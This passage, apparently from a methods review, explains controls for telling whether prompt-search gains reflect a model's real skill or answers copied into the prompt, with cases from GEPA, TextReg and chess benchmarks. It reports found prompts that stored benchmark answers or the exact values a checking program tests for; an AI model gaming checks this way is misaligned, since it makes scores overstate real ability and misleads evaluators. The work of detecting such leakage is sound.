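Scoring the resulting prompt on the search dates, against the shuffled weekdays, shows how much the search can store in the prompt. Knowing the calendar doesn't help predict shuffled weekdays, so a score well above the share of the most common weekday suggests copied answers. Luck probably also raises the score somewhat, because the search keeps the highest-scoring candidate.

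Scoring the same prompt on the held-out dates, against the true weekdays, shows how much of the gain the search could produce without correct answers. In the invented example, the score rises from 41% to 50%, so nine of the original 27 points did not depend on correct answers. With weekdays evenly spread, those nine points can't come from patterns in the answers. They could come from general advice, such as to work step by step, which would be evidence of a latent skill. They could also come from a calendar rule that the proposing model had learned before the search and wrote into the prompt.

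The other 18 points are not necessarily due to learned patterns. A search needs correct answers to tell good advice from bad, so shuffling them can also stop it from finding a prompt that brings out a real skill.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran a similar experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A language model rewrote the prompt using problems, Claude's answers and an answer key. In some runs, the researchers deliberately put wrong answers in the key. For multiple-choice science questions, they marked the option after the correct one. For logic puzzles about who is lying, they used a random answer, and for arithmetic with unfamiliar operations, they added a random number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer.

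On all three tasks, the prompts from these runs did not score significantly lower on test problems than prompts from runs with correct answers. Melcer and colleagues think the searches mostly fixed the format of the answers or added general advice, such as to reason step by step, avoid concluding "unknown" or stay within the length limit. The searches rarely produced advice based on a particular question. If so, patterns in the search answers contributed little to these gains.

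The evidence is weaker for searches that chose among candidate prompts on a selection set. They had only five runs, which gave a 12% chance of detecting a large difference. Searches in which each new prompt replaced the old one had 30 runs per setting and a 79% chance. In one comparison on the arithmetic task, using wrong answers for selection as well did lower the score.

On the logic puzzles, leaving out the answers lowered the score in the 30-run comparisons, although wrong answers had not, possibly because even a wrong answer shows what form an answer should take. A tester who wants to remove that help too would need a run with no answers.

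Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used another way to remove information about correctness: they rewarded a model at random. They retrained the model's weights instead of searching for a prompt, so their results don't directly apply to prompt search. They prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, and they present the method as a response to Hewitt and Liang's question about probes. On synthetic arithmetic problems, a version of the open model OLMo-2 from the end of its main training gained 79.5 points with rewards for correct answers and 4.3 with random rewards. A slightly later version, which had begun training on more carefully selected material, gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards.

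A prompt search could borrow the idea by choosing among its candidates at random. Their average held-out gain would measure what the proposing model contributes without guidance from scores. The control has to use the average because picking the best candidate by its true score would reintroduce the correct answers. However, an average can hide wide variation. Four of the eight runs behind Mao and colleagues' average gain of 26.8 points started at 13.5% and ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

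### Removing the skill

Instead of randomising the model's memory, a tester can invent facts. For a task about birthplaces, the tester makes up people and their birthplaces, then runs the whole search on them. The model can't have stored these facts, so any success on the held-out people must come from patterns or leakage.

How the tester assigns the answers determines which patterns the control can detect. If the tester assigns birthplaces at random but keeps each one as common as in the real data, the control can detect only the effect of answer frequency. To include clues from names as well, the tester must assign Italian cities to people with Italian-sounding names about as often as in the real data.

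For the weekday task, the tester can invent a calendar with months such as "Brindle" and assign its weekdays at random. In the table, the found prompt scores 15% on this calendar, about what guessing would give. A score of 30% would suggest that answers had leaked. The control is uninformative if the model responds that Brindle is not a month, because both prompts then score zero for reasons unrelated to the search.

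The tester can also repeat the search on a model known to lack the skill, such as a smaller or older model that fails weekday problems under every prompt anyone has tried. This is an advantage over using a random network because the model understands language and can respond to a hint like "consecrated". If this model gains about as much as the main model, the gain probably comes from a method in the prompt or from patterns in the search problems.

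In the table, the weaker model's score rises only from 15% to 17%. This is evidence against the prompt supplying a simple pattern, such as a common weekday, but the prompt could still supply a method that the weaker model can't follow. A large gain would also be ambiguous, because the weaker model might already have some of the skill.

### How often researchers use these controls

Published prompt searches, even those from 2025 and 2026, rarely include controls of this kind. The experiment by Melcer and colleagues is the closest recent example, but it was designed to test whether written feedback works like a mathematical gradient, not whether the model had a latent skill.

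In research on probes, by contrast, these controls are familiar, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the inner workings of models, describes them as a baseline. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that probes for a three-way classification on 13 models scored between 69% and 91% with real labels and about 33%, or chance, with shuffled ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only short strings of letters from the text.

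*Refit the Probe* (2026) repeats the shuffling ten times and gives the control probes the same capacity and training budget as the real ones. Repeating the shuffling would also be useful in prompt searches, and each shuffled search should try the same number of candidate prompts, of the same length, as the original search.

The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a model's internal state at a given point in its reasoning will help it solve a problem. States from earlier points help more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore gives each position its own random label. In the weekday task, a tester who suspects that a prompt stores facts about years could similarly assign each year a random weekday as the answer for every date in that year. If the resulting prompt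 predicts these made-up weekdays for new dates in the same years, the search can learn facts about years that have nothing to do with the calendar.

Some researchers instead choose facts that are hard to guess. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied whether models store facts that they don't express. They kept four of 24 relations: spouse, author, manufacturer and record label. They also removed questions that contained the answer, which rules out questions like "Which company makes the BMW M Coupe?"

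Even these relations may not be free of patterns. In LAMA, one label is the answer to 37.5% of the record-label questions. LAMA includes only single-token answers, so the questions that Gekhman and colleagues used may have less lopsided answers, but it is still worth counting how often each answer appears.

The lack of controls matters most when researchers choose a different prompt for each fact. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with about 100 wordings for each relation. The average wording scored 34.3%, and the best wording for each relation scored 71.0%. When they counted a fact as known if any wording produced it, the score reached 87.6%, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the facts the model contains. But if some wordings make "London" a more likely answer and others "Paris", one of them may produce the right answer about a person who wasn't in the model's training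 data. Testing the same wordings on invented people would show how often this happens.

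## Taking copied answers out of a found prompt

Controls estimate how much a search could gain without the skill. If the found prompt consists of ordinary words, the tester can also look for copied answers directly, take them out and see how well the rest of the prompt works. The inspection has five steps:

1. Read the whole prompt and note every passage about a particular problem.
2. Use a program to find word sequences that the prompt shares with the problems or their answers.
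3. Mark each passage as a rule or an answer.
4. Delete the answers and leave everything else unchanged. The result is the stripped prompt.
5. Score the seed prompt, the full found prompt and the stripped prompt on the same held-out problems.

The tester should finish the first four steps before seeing any held-out score. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep changing what counts as an answer until the stripped prompt scores as well as the full one.

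### Finding the copied text

Some copied material is easy to spot because it has its own heading. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA rewrote the prompt of an agent that does command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, then to 195 after a second round. Much of the new text was lessons listed under the names of individual tasks. The lesson on setting up a web server, for example, gives the exact folder and status code that the checking program tests for.

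Other copied material is mixed in with sensible advice. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) includes a GEPA prompt for short programming exercises with incomplete instructions. The prompt contains an instruction to use the exact function name requested, which is good advice for any exercise. It also contains a value from an exercise the model had failed, in the form of a requirement that one function return about 78.54 for a radius of 5. The formula printed beside that value, 2πr², gives about 157, so a model that used it would fail the exercise again.

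A program can find copied wording that a reader misses. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* describes a simple one that puts the prompt in lower case, removes the punctuation, and searches the files of problems and answers for every run of eight words in the prompt. Only 3 of 19 prompts had a match, and the matches were harmless phrases such as "the set of all finite subsets of r".

Eight words is too long for some tasks. "14 July 1789 was a Tuesday" has only six, so this search would miss it. For the weekday task, it would be better to look for each search date in every common format and read the words around it.

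Richter and colleagues needed a measure that works on longer answers. In their method, a language model writes a prompt for each problem with the reference answer in view, and some of these prompts give the answer away. They calculate

share copied = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

where P, A and Q are the sets of six-character sequences in the prompt, the answer and the question. This is the fraction of the answer's own sequences that turn up in the prompt, leaving out those already in the question. They rejected prompts above a cutoff of 0.25 to 0.45, depending on the task, which almost none of the benchmarks' own fully specified prompts exceeded.

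The measure suits long answers, such as a page of code or a worked solution, but not one-word answers. "Tuesday" has only two six-character sequences, so any prompt that mentions Tuesday would score 100% for every date that fell on a Tuesday.

Richter and colleagues point out that it also misses paraphrases. It misses prompts that contain only the last line of a long solution too, so they rejected any prompt with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", which raised the rejection rate for medical questions from 6.7% to 18.0%. They also asked another model to reconstruct the reference answer from the question and the prompt. This can expose a paraphrase, but the second model may solve the problem itself, so the tester should check how often it succeeds without the prompt.

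### Rule or answer

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) defines a leaked answer narrowly. Its method supplies hints for mathematics problems, and a language model checks each hint against the true answer. A hint counts as a leak if it states the answer or an equivalent value, but not if it describes only a strategy or a partial setup. By this definition, "1 January 1789 was a Thursday" does not leak the weekday of 14 July 1789, although it helps the model work out the weekday of any date in that year.

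*SkillRevise* (2026), which revises written guides for AI agents, uses a broader definition. A guide may describe how to find or check a value, but it should not store the value as a constant. This rule would exclude the entry for 1 January 1789 but allow advice to begin by working out the weekday of 1 January. The broader definition is more useful in a test for a latent skill because the model has to supply the removed facts itself.

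Some passages are still hard to classify. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. Part of the resulting prompt explains when a point lies on a segment of fixed length that runs from the x-axis to the y-axis. The explanation applies to any problem about such segments, but few competition problems are about them. Gao and colleagues describe the prompt as memorizing its training set. The prompt didn't help on the 2025 problems, where the model scored 46.9% with it and 47.0% without it.

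A tester could mark such passages as narrow rules and make two stripped prompts, one that keeps them and one that leaves them out. If the two prompts score about the same, it doesn't matter how the passages are classified.

The inspection has to cover the finished prompt, even if the search has safeguards against copying. *AgentGrad* (2026) condenses feedback on individual problems into general advice before it rewrites a prompt. A language model judge found answers in 22.4% of the outputs at the first stage, 11.5% at the second, and none of the 312 pieces of general advice. Yet 3 of the 48 final prompts contained details of particular problems. These details may have come from worked examples, which the program that wrote the prompts had also received.

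### A research agent with an answer key

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports most of this inspection for one system. The system answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents and writing a report with citations. One prompt directs the planning and writing, and another directs the document searches. GEPA rewrote both prompts, using 24 questions to search for better versions and 24 to select among them. Another 500 questions were held out, and no topic appeared in more than one set.

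Each report received a reward between 0 and 1. A wrong answer scored zero. A report with the right answer was graded entirely on its citations: whether the links worked (25% of the reward), whether the sources were relevant (30%), whether they supported the claims (30%), and whether the numbering was correct (15%).

Lumer and colleagues ran the search three times:

| Run | Gain on selection set | Held-out gain | 95% interval for held-out gain |
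|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.051 to 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.104 to 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.140 |

The average held-out gain was 0.107, so the prompts helped with new topics. The judges were language models from the same company as the agent and could have favoured its style. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 held-out tasks with a judge from another company and found a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges.

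They then read the winning prompts from the first run. Sections headed "Known Benchmark Facts" and "Known Prior Research Hints" paired search questions with their answers and source addresses. One entry gave the number of languages that an AI model supports, and another gave the date of a central bank's policy. These sections made up 52% of the planning prompt and 39% of the searching prompt by word count. Several of the copied answers didn't match the dataset's answers.

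The rest of the text included rules that apply to any topic. Under these rules, the agent must put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection.

To see what the rules contributed, Lumer and colleagues deleted the two sections, along with two sample citations that contained answers. On 100 held-out tasks, the average reward was 0.684 for the seed prompts, 0.731 for the stripped prompts and 0.767 for the full ones.

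| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped minus seed | 0.047 | −0.011 to 0.106 |
| Full minus stripped | 0.036 | −0.021 to 0.096 |
| Full minus seed | 0.083 | 0.019 to 0.148 |

Lumer and colleagues conclude that the rules recover about 57% of the gain and that the remainder can't be separated from noise. The gain from the rules can't be separated from noise either, since its interval also includes zero, so the results are compatible with the rules producing the whole gain or almost none of it. Using all 500 held-out tasks would have narrowed the margin on each of the first two differences from about 0.06 to 0.026, enough to distinguish a gain of 0.047 from zero.

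The two deleted sample citations also showed the agent what a good citation looks like, so losing them could lower the reward on any topic. A tester can avoid this by replacing such examples with invented ones in the same form.

The stripped version is the prompt GEPA found with the copied answers removed, although the paper calls it a "hand-written recipe". It is therefore evidence about the rules GEPA found, and doesn't show that a person would have thought of them without the search.

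Another experiment suggests where the rules came from. GEPA's prompt writer normally received itemized feedback, such as a note that a link had failed or that a source did not support a claim. Lumer and colleagues compared this with three other kinds of feedback, running each search twice and scoring all the resulting prompts on the same 120 held-out tasks:

| Feedback to the search | Gain on selection set | Held-out gain |
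|---|---|---|
| Itemized | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Itemized, with coarser scores | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Itemized, with each report scored three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One overall score | 0.040 | −0.021 |

The average held-out gain was negative in searches that used only an overall score. This makes sense, because a writer can't tell from a score of 0.6 what to fix, but one who learns that a source doesn't support a claim can add a rule about checking sources. The evidence is weak, however, because one of the two searches with an overall score accepted no new prompt, so the negative average comes from a single prompt. Lumer and colleagues describe the averages as directional.

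### Were the copied answers inert?

Lumer and colleagues argue that the copied answers did not raise the reward, even on the questions they came from. On the 24 search questions, the reward rose from 0.695 with the seed prompt to 0.784 with the full prompt. They report this gain as 0.090, which is close to the gain of 0.079 on unseen topics and well below the gain of 0.202 on the selection set.

They also compared two halves of the search set. Questions on topics whose answers appeared word for word in the prompt gained 0.089, and the rest gained 0.090. On 96 new questions about the same topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics with copied answers and 0.154 for the others, so the copied text seems, if anything, to have reduced the gain.

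But copied answers could not have raised the reward much, because the agent already answered 22 of the 24 search questions correctly (about 92%) with the seed prompts. If the copied text had corrected the other two answers, and their citations had been as good as usual, the average reward would have risen by only about 0.06. The share of correct answers did not change, so the copied text did not improve correctness overall. That would also happen if the answers to the two failed questions were missing from the prompt or copied wrongly.

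The copied source addresses could have improved the citations, which had more room for improvement. The equal gains in the two halves of the search set are evidence against a large effect of this kind, but each half has only 12 questions. On the 500 held-out tasks, the change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the search questions varied as much, the difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 0.26. The 95% interval for the gain on all 24 questions would run from about −0.04 to 0.22. This range includes 0.202, although Lumer and colleagues say the gain is nowhere near that figure.

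The agent may also have ignored the copied answers because it could look things up. A model without a search tool might rely on them much more. In the hearsay experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, which scored only correctness, the gain was much larger when the prompt search could use the test problems.

*P^2O* (2026), which uses GEPA prompts while training a model, gives a more general reason not to worry about copying. A prompt that contains only the answer to a training problem doesn't help with separate validation problems, so selection discards it. This is a good argument about prompts that contain only answers, but the research agent's winning prompts also contained useful rules, and selection kept the copied answers along with them.

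### A test that would settle it

Lumer and colleagues ran the full prompts on both the search questions and the held-out ones, but they ran the stripped prompts only on held-out questions. Copied answers can help on the questions they came from, so the missing comparison is full against stripped on the search questions. The weekday task, with invented scores, shows how to use it:

| Prompt | 100 search dates | 200 held-out dates |
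|---|---|---|
| Seed | 41% | 41% |
| Full | 80% | 68% |
| Stripped | 70% | 67% |

Deleting the copied answers lowers the score by 10 points on the search dates and by one point on the held-out dates. The one-point drop is an estimate of any general effect of the deletion, such as losing helpful examples, which leaves nine points that came from the answers themselves. Without the copied answers, the prompt still gains 26 points on the held-out dates, so they explain almost none of the transfer.

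For the research agent, the tester should focus on questions that the agent gets wrong with the seed prompts and whose correct answers appear in the full prompts. The tester should report correctness separately from citation quality. The tester could replace the deleted entries with entries of the same length about unrelated topics, so that the full and stripped prompts differ only in whether the copied facts are relevant. Each question needs many runs, because there may be only a handful of suitable questions.

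A randomized version would use those runs efficiently. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied lists of lessons that AI agents write for themselves. They divided each list into eight blocks and randomly included or left out each block in every practice run. The difference in average success between runs with and without a block estimates its effect, averaged over the combinations of other blocks, so a single set of runs is enough to estimate all eight effects.

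To test copied answers, the tester would make each answer a separate block and compare runs with and without it on the question it answers. If half the runs include the answer, the standard error of its effect on correctness is at most about 1/√n for n runs. About 400 runs over a dozen questions would therefore measure the average effect on those questions to within about 10 percentage points, or two standard errors.

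Measuring a passage's effect can also show that good-sounding advice does harm. Pham and colleagues found a list with a rule to always give a specific answer when finishing a task. The model that wrote the list had marked the rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. But many of the tasks called for no answer. On those tasks, the agent wrongly gave one 69.0% of the time with that block of rules in the prompt, and 37.5% of the time without it. So a stripped prompt can do badly because of a rule that the tester rightly kept.

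### Why the gap between gains does not measure memorization

In the first run, the research agent gained 0.202 on the selection set and 0.079 on the held-out set, a gap of 0.123. Memorization was an unlikely cause of this gap even before anyone tested the prompts on the search questions. The prompts contained a lot of copied text, but the selection questions shared no topics with the search questions, so answers copied from the search set had almost no way to raise the selection score.

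Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to luck in choosing the best of several candidates on 24 questions with noisy judges. Hu and Tang break such a gap down using a prompt's inflation, which is its selection score minus its held-out score. A gain is overstated by the found prompt's inflation minus the seed's. The research agent's winning prompts scored 0.874 in selection and 0.781 on held-out questions, an inflation of 0.093. The seed prompts scored 0.672 and 0.702, an inflation of −0.030. About a quarter of the gap therefore arose because the seed prompts scored lower on the selection questions than on the held-out ones, which is unrelated to what GEPA wrote.

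Luck could easily explain the rest. If rewards vary as much on the selection questions as on the held-out ones, a gain measured on 24 questions has a standard error of about 0.065. If the errors of six equally good candidates were independent, the best-scoring one would then look about 0.08 better than it is. The overestimate would be somewhat smaller in practice, but a gap of 0.123 would still not be surprising.

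The gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three runs. Lumer and colleagues take this variation as evidence that the gap doesn't measure memorization. The variation fits their explanation but is weak evidence against copying, because each run produced different prompts, which could have contained different amounts of copied text.

The amount of copied text can be just as misleading. Among the first run's seven candidates, those with a larger share of copied text tended to have higher selection scores (correlation 0.83). Lumer and colleagues explain that GEPA added useful rules and copied answers in the same series of edits, so both grew together.

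A prompt full of copied answers can also show no gap if the answers don't help on either the selection set or the held-out set. When the search writes prompts from the same problems it uses for selection, copying and luck can both widen the gap. In the invented weekday scores, the full prompt's gains on the two sets differ by 12 points. The stripped prompt's scores show that nine of those points come from copied answers and three from luck or differences between the dates.

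## Testing on harder problems, other tasks and other models

A found prompt that contains no copied answers may still depend on something narrower than the skill, such as a rule that works only for dates in one century. A held-out test won't detect this if its dates come from the same source as the search dates. A tester can check for it by keeping the prompt fixed and trying it on problems that differ more and more from the search problems, and then on another model.

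| Test | Weekday example | Explanation it weakens | Explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems, same source | More dates from the same Sunday newspaper | The prompt contains copied answers | The source has a common answer, such as Sunday |
| New source | Dates from a parish register | The prompt exploits a pattern in the first source | The prompt has a rule that covers only part of the task |
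| Harder variant | Dates from another century | The rule covers only part of the task | The prompt has a complete method for weekdays |
| Another task that needs the skill | The number of days between two dates | The prompt has a method for weekdays only | The prompt has a method that covers both tasks |
| Another model | The same dates | The wording suits only one model | The prompt supplies a method or a common answer |

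Suppose the search dates all fall in the twentieth century, and the found prompt contains the calendar recipe from the first section without its century code. That code is zero for the 1900s, so the recipe works on every held-out date from the same century. It correctly gives Friday for 14 July 1989, but it also gives Friday for 14 July 1789, which was a Tuesday. A test on eighteenth-century dates would expose the missing code. A prompt that included the code would pass this test, but it would still be supplying the method.

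The weekday recipe is not enough to count the days between two dates. It gives Thursday for 4 July 1776 and Tuesday for 14 July 1789, which shows only that the number of days between them leaves a remainder of five when divided by seven. To get the full count of 4,758, the model has to use the lengths of the months and count the leap years. The tester must change the found prompt to ask for a count of days instead of a weekday, and should make the same change in the seed prompt. If the found prompt still produces a gain, the recipe is probably not the cause.

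Success on a very different test rules out more explanations, but failure is harder to interpret because more has changed. A model might handle the calendar correctly and still get 4,758 wrong because of a multiplication error. The tester should therefore also run the seed prompt on the new problems.

### Rules that stop working on harder problems

A search can find a shortcut that passes an ordinary held-out test. In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023) ran a prompt search on addition problems in base eight, where 5 + 6 = 13, without specifying the base. The search produced a prompt with instructions to add the numbers as usual, then add 2 if both were below 50 and 22 otherwise. This rule gives the right answer for 5 + 6 and for 75 + 7, which is 104 in base eight. For 12 + 13, it gives 27 instead of 25. Prompts with such shortcuts scored 37% on test problems.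 A prompt that correctly specified base-eight addition scored 17%, or 28% after a search had improved it.

Testing on longer numbers would help show whether a model is using the shortcut. A model that followed the shortcut exactly would be right on about 39% of random pairs of two-digit numbers in base eight, but on only about 8% of three-digit pairs.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this kind of failure prompt distributional overfitting. They define a prompt's generalization gap as

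gap = error on the new kind of problem − error on the search problems

A search overfits in this sense when it lowers the error on the search problems and widens the gap. The prompt may still do well on held-out problems from the same source. The definition also covers prompts that help on both the search problems and the new ones. In an invented example, a search cuts the error from 59% to 20% on twentieth-century dates and from 59% to 40% on eighteenth-century ones. The gap grows from zero to 20 points, although the prompt helps in both centuries. A tester therefore learns more from the gain over the seed prompt on the new problems than from the gap.

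Fu and colleagues blame narrow instructions that pile up during the search. In a task about counting objects, a broad instruction would be to list each item before giving the total. A narrow one would be to count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits. They describe the waste with a formula:

inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope)

An instruction's scope runs from 0 to 1 and measures how relevant it is across the whole range of problems. A 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 20, and a 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 has an inefficiency of 180. Scope is hard to measure, so their method, TextReg, never calculates this number. It works on length and scope separately:

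1. A language model sorts the feedback on wrong answers into general rules, fixes for single cases and remarks on style, and passes on only the general rules. It favours rules that have come up repeatedly.
2. After each rewrite, a program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a language model judges whether the instructions have become narrower.
3. If either has happened, the next request for a rewrite includes advice to shorten or generalise the prompt, as long as it still makes the necessary corrections.

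Fu and colleagues searched for prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested the prompts on puzzles with five and seven. In the deduction puzzles, the model works out the order of the objects from clues. In the tracking puzzles, it follows the objects through a series of swaps. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, which rewrites a prompt in response to written criticism, and REVOLVE, which also considers how the answers have changed during the search. They used Qwen2.5-7B to answer the problems during the search and tested the prompts on four other small models. The table gives average accuracy over those four models.

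| Test | Plain step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction, five objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 56.9% |
| Deduction, seven objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 46.4% | 51.5% |
| Tracking, five objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 62.3% | 68.4% |
| Tracking, seven objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 64.1% |

On held-out deduction puzzles with three objects, TextGrad raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 91.0% to 92.2%. Its prompts did worse than the plain prompt on the harder deduction puzzles but better on the harder tracking puzzles, so a search on easy problems doesn't always hurt performance on hard ones. TextReg beat the plain prompt by about two points on deduction and 12 on tracking.

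TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 tokens to 351 over the 12-step search. On two of the test models, accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts grew to 160 tokens and reached 47.0%. Length can't be the whole explanation, because REVOLVE's prompts were shorter than TextReg's, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%. When Fu and colleagues removed the filter for narrow feedback, accuracy on the harder puzzles fell on all four models. This supports their account, although they give no direct measure of how narrow the instructions were.

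Part of TextReg's lead over TextGrad came from extra computation, because TextReg makes about twice as many calls to the model that writes the prompts. When TextGrad could make a similar number of calls and choose the best of eight rewrites at each step, the lead fell from 5–9 points to 0.5–5.4 points.

The main test also changed both the puzzles and the model, so either change could explain a drop. In a smaller experiment that used the same model for search and test, TextReg still beat TextGrad on seven-object tracking, 50.8% to 47.6% on Llama-3-8B and 93.3% to 91.6% on Phi-3.5 Mini.

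An experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that the choice of model can matter a lot. They searched for prompts on one collection of school arithmetic problems and tested them on two others. On three of the models, every method's prompts scored within two points of the plain prompt. On Phi-3.5 Mini, however, TextGrad's prompts scored about ten points below the plain prompt on both test collections.

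### One phrase that helped on many tasks

The best-known prompt that works across tasks is "Let's think step by step", which Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added to problems from 12 datasets in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then asked it for the final answer in a second request. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. It also rose from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four names, and from 49.3% to 67.5% on working out a date from a short description.

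Like OPRO's "Take a deep breath" instruction, the phrase contains no answers or task-specific methods. It seems to have brought out a general ability to work through intermediate steps. Consistent with this, the phrase made little difference on the two easiest arithmetic datasets, where one step is often enough, and didn't help with common-sense questions.

Some of the gains depended on the wording of the prompt that Kojima and colleagues used without the phrase. On a task about whether a coin ends up heads, adding the phrase raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%. When they ended both prompts with "The answer is", the score rose from 53.8% to 87.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same change turned a gain of 42 points into a loss of two. A poor seed prompt can therefore make a phrase look much more effective than it is.

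The phrase now adds little on many models because they reason without it. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that explicit step-by-step prompts help reasoning models very little. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that such prompts may interfere with how these models already work.

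Reasoning can still matter when step-by-step prompting adds little, because a model may reason without being asked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues told 29 open-weight models to show no working, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. With step-by-step prompting, the most accurate of the study's 36 models gained 2.7 points over its answers when asked to reply directly, but 16.0 points over its answers when forced to. Developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, so a tester may be unable to measure what those models do without it. Step-by-step reasoning is no longer a latent skill in such models, because an ordinary request already brings it out.

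### Why gains fail to carry over

Advice that helps on one task may do harm on another. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for such advice in the logs of prompt searches on 11 benchmarks. Their main analysis covers 2,095 steps, each of which turned one prompt into the next. For each kind of edit, they compared how much accuracy changed when a step included it and when it didn't. They weighted the steps to allow for differences between the prompts before the edit. Four results survived a correction for the number of comparisons:

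| Edit | Task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Joining last letters | −6.0 points |
| Advice to monitor the reasoning | Joining last letters | +6.2 points |

If these differences reflect the effects of the edits, a search that keeps any edit that helps on its own task will end up with instructions that don't suit other tasks. An instruction to be brief, for example, may do no harm on a task with one-step answers but cut short the reasoning on a logic problem.

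We can't tell from the logs whether the edits caused the changes. A search may add reminders because a prompt is already doing badly, and one step often makes several edits. The arithmetic result came mainly from MultiArith, where the unweighted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on GSM8K. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems also started at 97% on average, which left little room for improvement. Gong and Wen compared edits on different tasks rather than moving one prompt between tasks.

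In the logs, step-by-step wording was associated with losses of about five points on arithmetic and gains of about five on joining letters, though neither result was significant after the correction. A small experiment gives another reason for caution. When Gong and Wen added step-by-step instructions and an answer marker to a fixed prompt, a small Qwen model's score rose from 7 to 15 out of 25 on GSM8K and from 0 to 1 out of 25 on joining letters. They note that vague advice written by a search may work differently from a carefully designed instruction. A tester can investigate why a prompt fails on a second task by removing one kind of advice at a time and rerunning the prompt on both tasks.

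### From chess puzzles to other models and to play

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests to prompts. They split 1,118 puzzles from the chess website Lichess evenly between the search and the test. To solve a puzzle, a model must find every move in a sequence of one to five correct moves. The seed prompt was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

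On the test puzzles, four of the eight models gained significantly from at least one of six search methods. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, no method raised the average score above the seed prompt's 31.7%. In the three models that Lesort and colleagues examined more closely, nearly all the gains were on puzzles with a difficulty rating below 2200. The search had included harder puzzles too, so unfamiliar difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern.

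They then tried prompts found for seven of the models on the other models, using the same test puzzles. Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. The prompt found for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of moves instead of writing text, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%, more than any search on DeepSeek itself had achieved on average, although Jev solved only 7.3% of the puzzles with the seed prompt. The prompt found for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the other seven.

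The DeepSeek result is less certain than it looks. The gain of 3.1 points amounts to about 17 puzzles. If the prompt changed the outcome on 10% of the puzzles, the gain would be a little over two standard errors, which is not exceptional among 49 comparisons. Lesort and colleagues also chose each prompt by its score on the test puzzles. This inflates the prompt's gain on the model it was chosen for, and may inflate its gains on models that respond to it in a similar way.

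Finally, three models played short games against the chess program Stockfish, from ten starting positions and with up to ten moves each. Lesort and colleagues measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice. The average loss fell slightly for all three models, from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn for Flash Lite, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Over 30 games, DeepSeek V4 Pro was checkmated six times instead of nine, and Qwen3.8 27B nine times instead of 14.

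These games are only weak evidence that the prompts failed to improve play. A few disastrous moves dominated the averages for DeepSeek and Qwen, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. Play also requires good decisions in balanced positions, where there may be no winning tactic to find, so a prompt could bring out a real skill at puzzles without helping in those positions.

### Moving a prompt to another model

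Other studies of transfer between models also give mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on one another's prompts for judging whether one text follows from another, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average. Ye and colleagues found no consistent pattern on three other models. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts tuned on Qwen3.5-9B to untangle overlapping conversations did worse than the seed prompt on Gemma-4-12B. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened prompts from two of six models worked on all the others, while those from one model worked on none.

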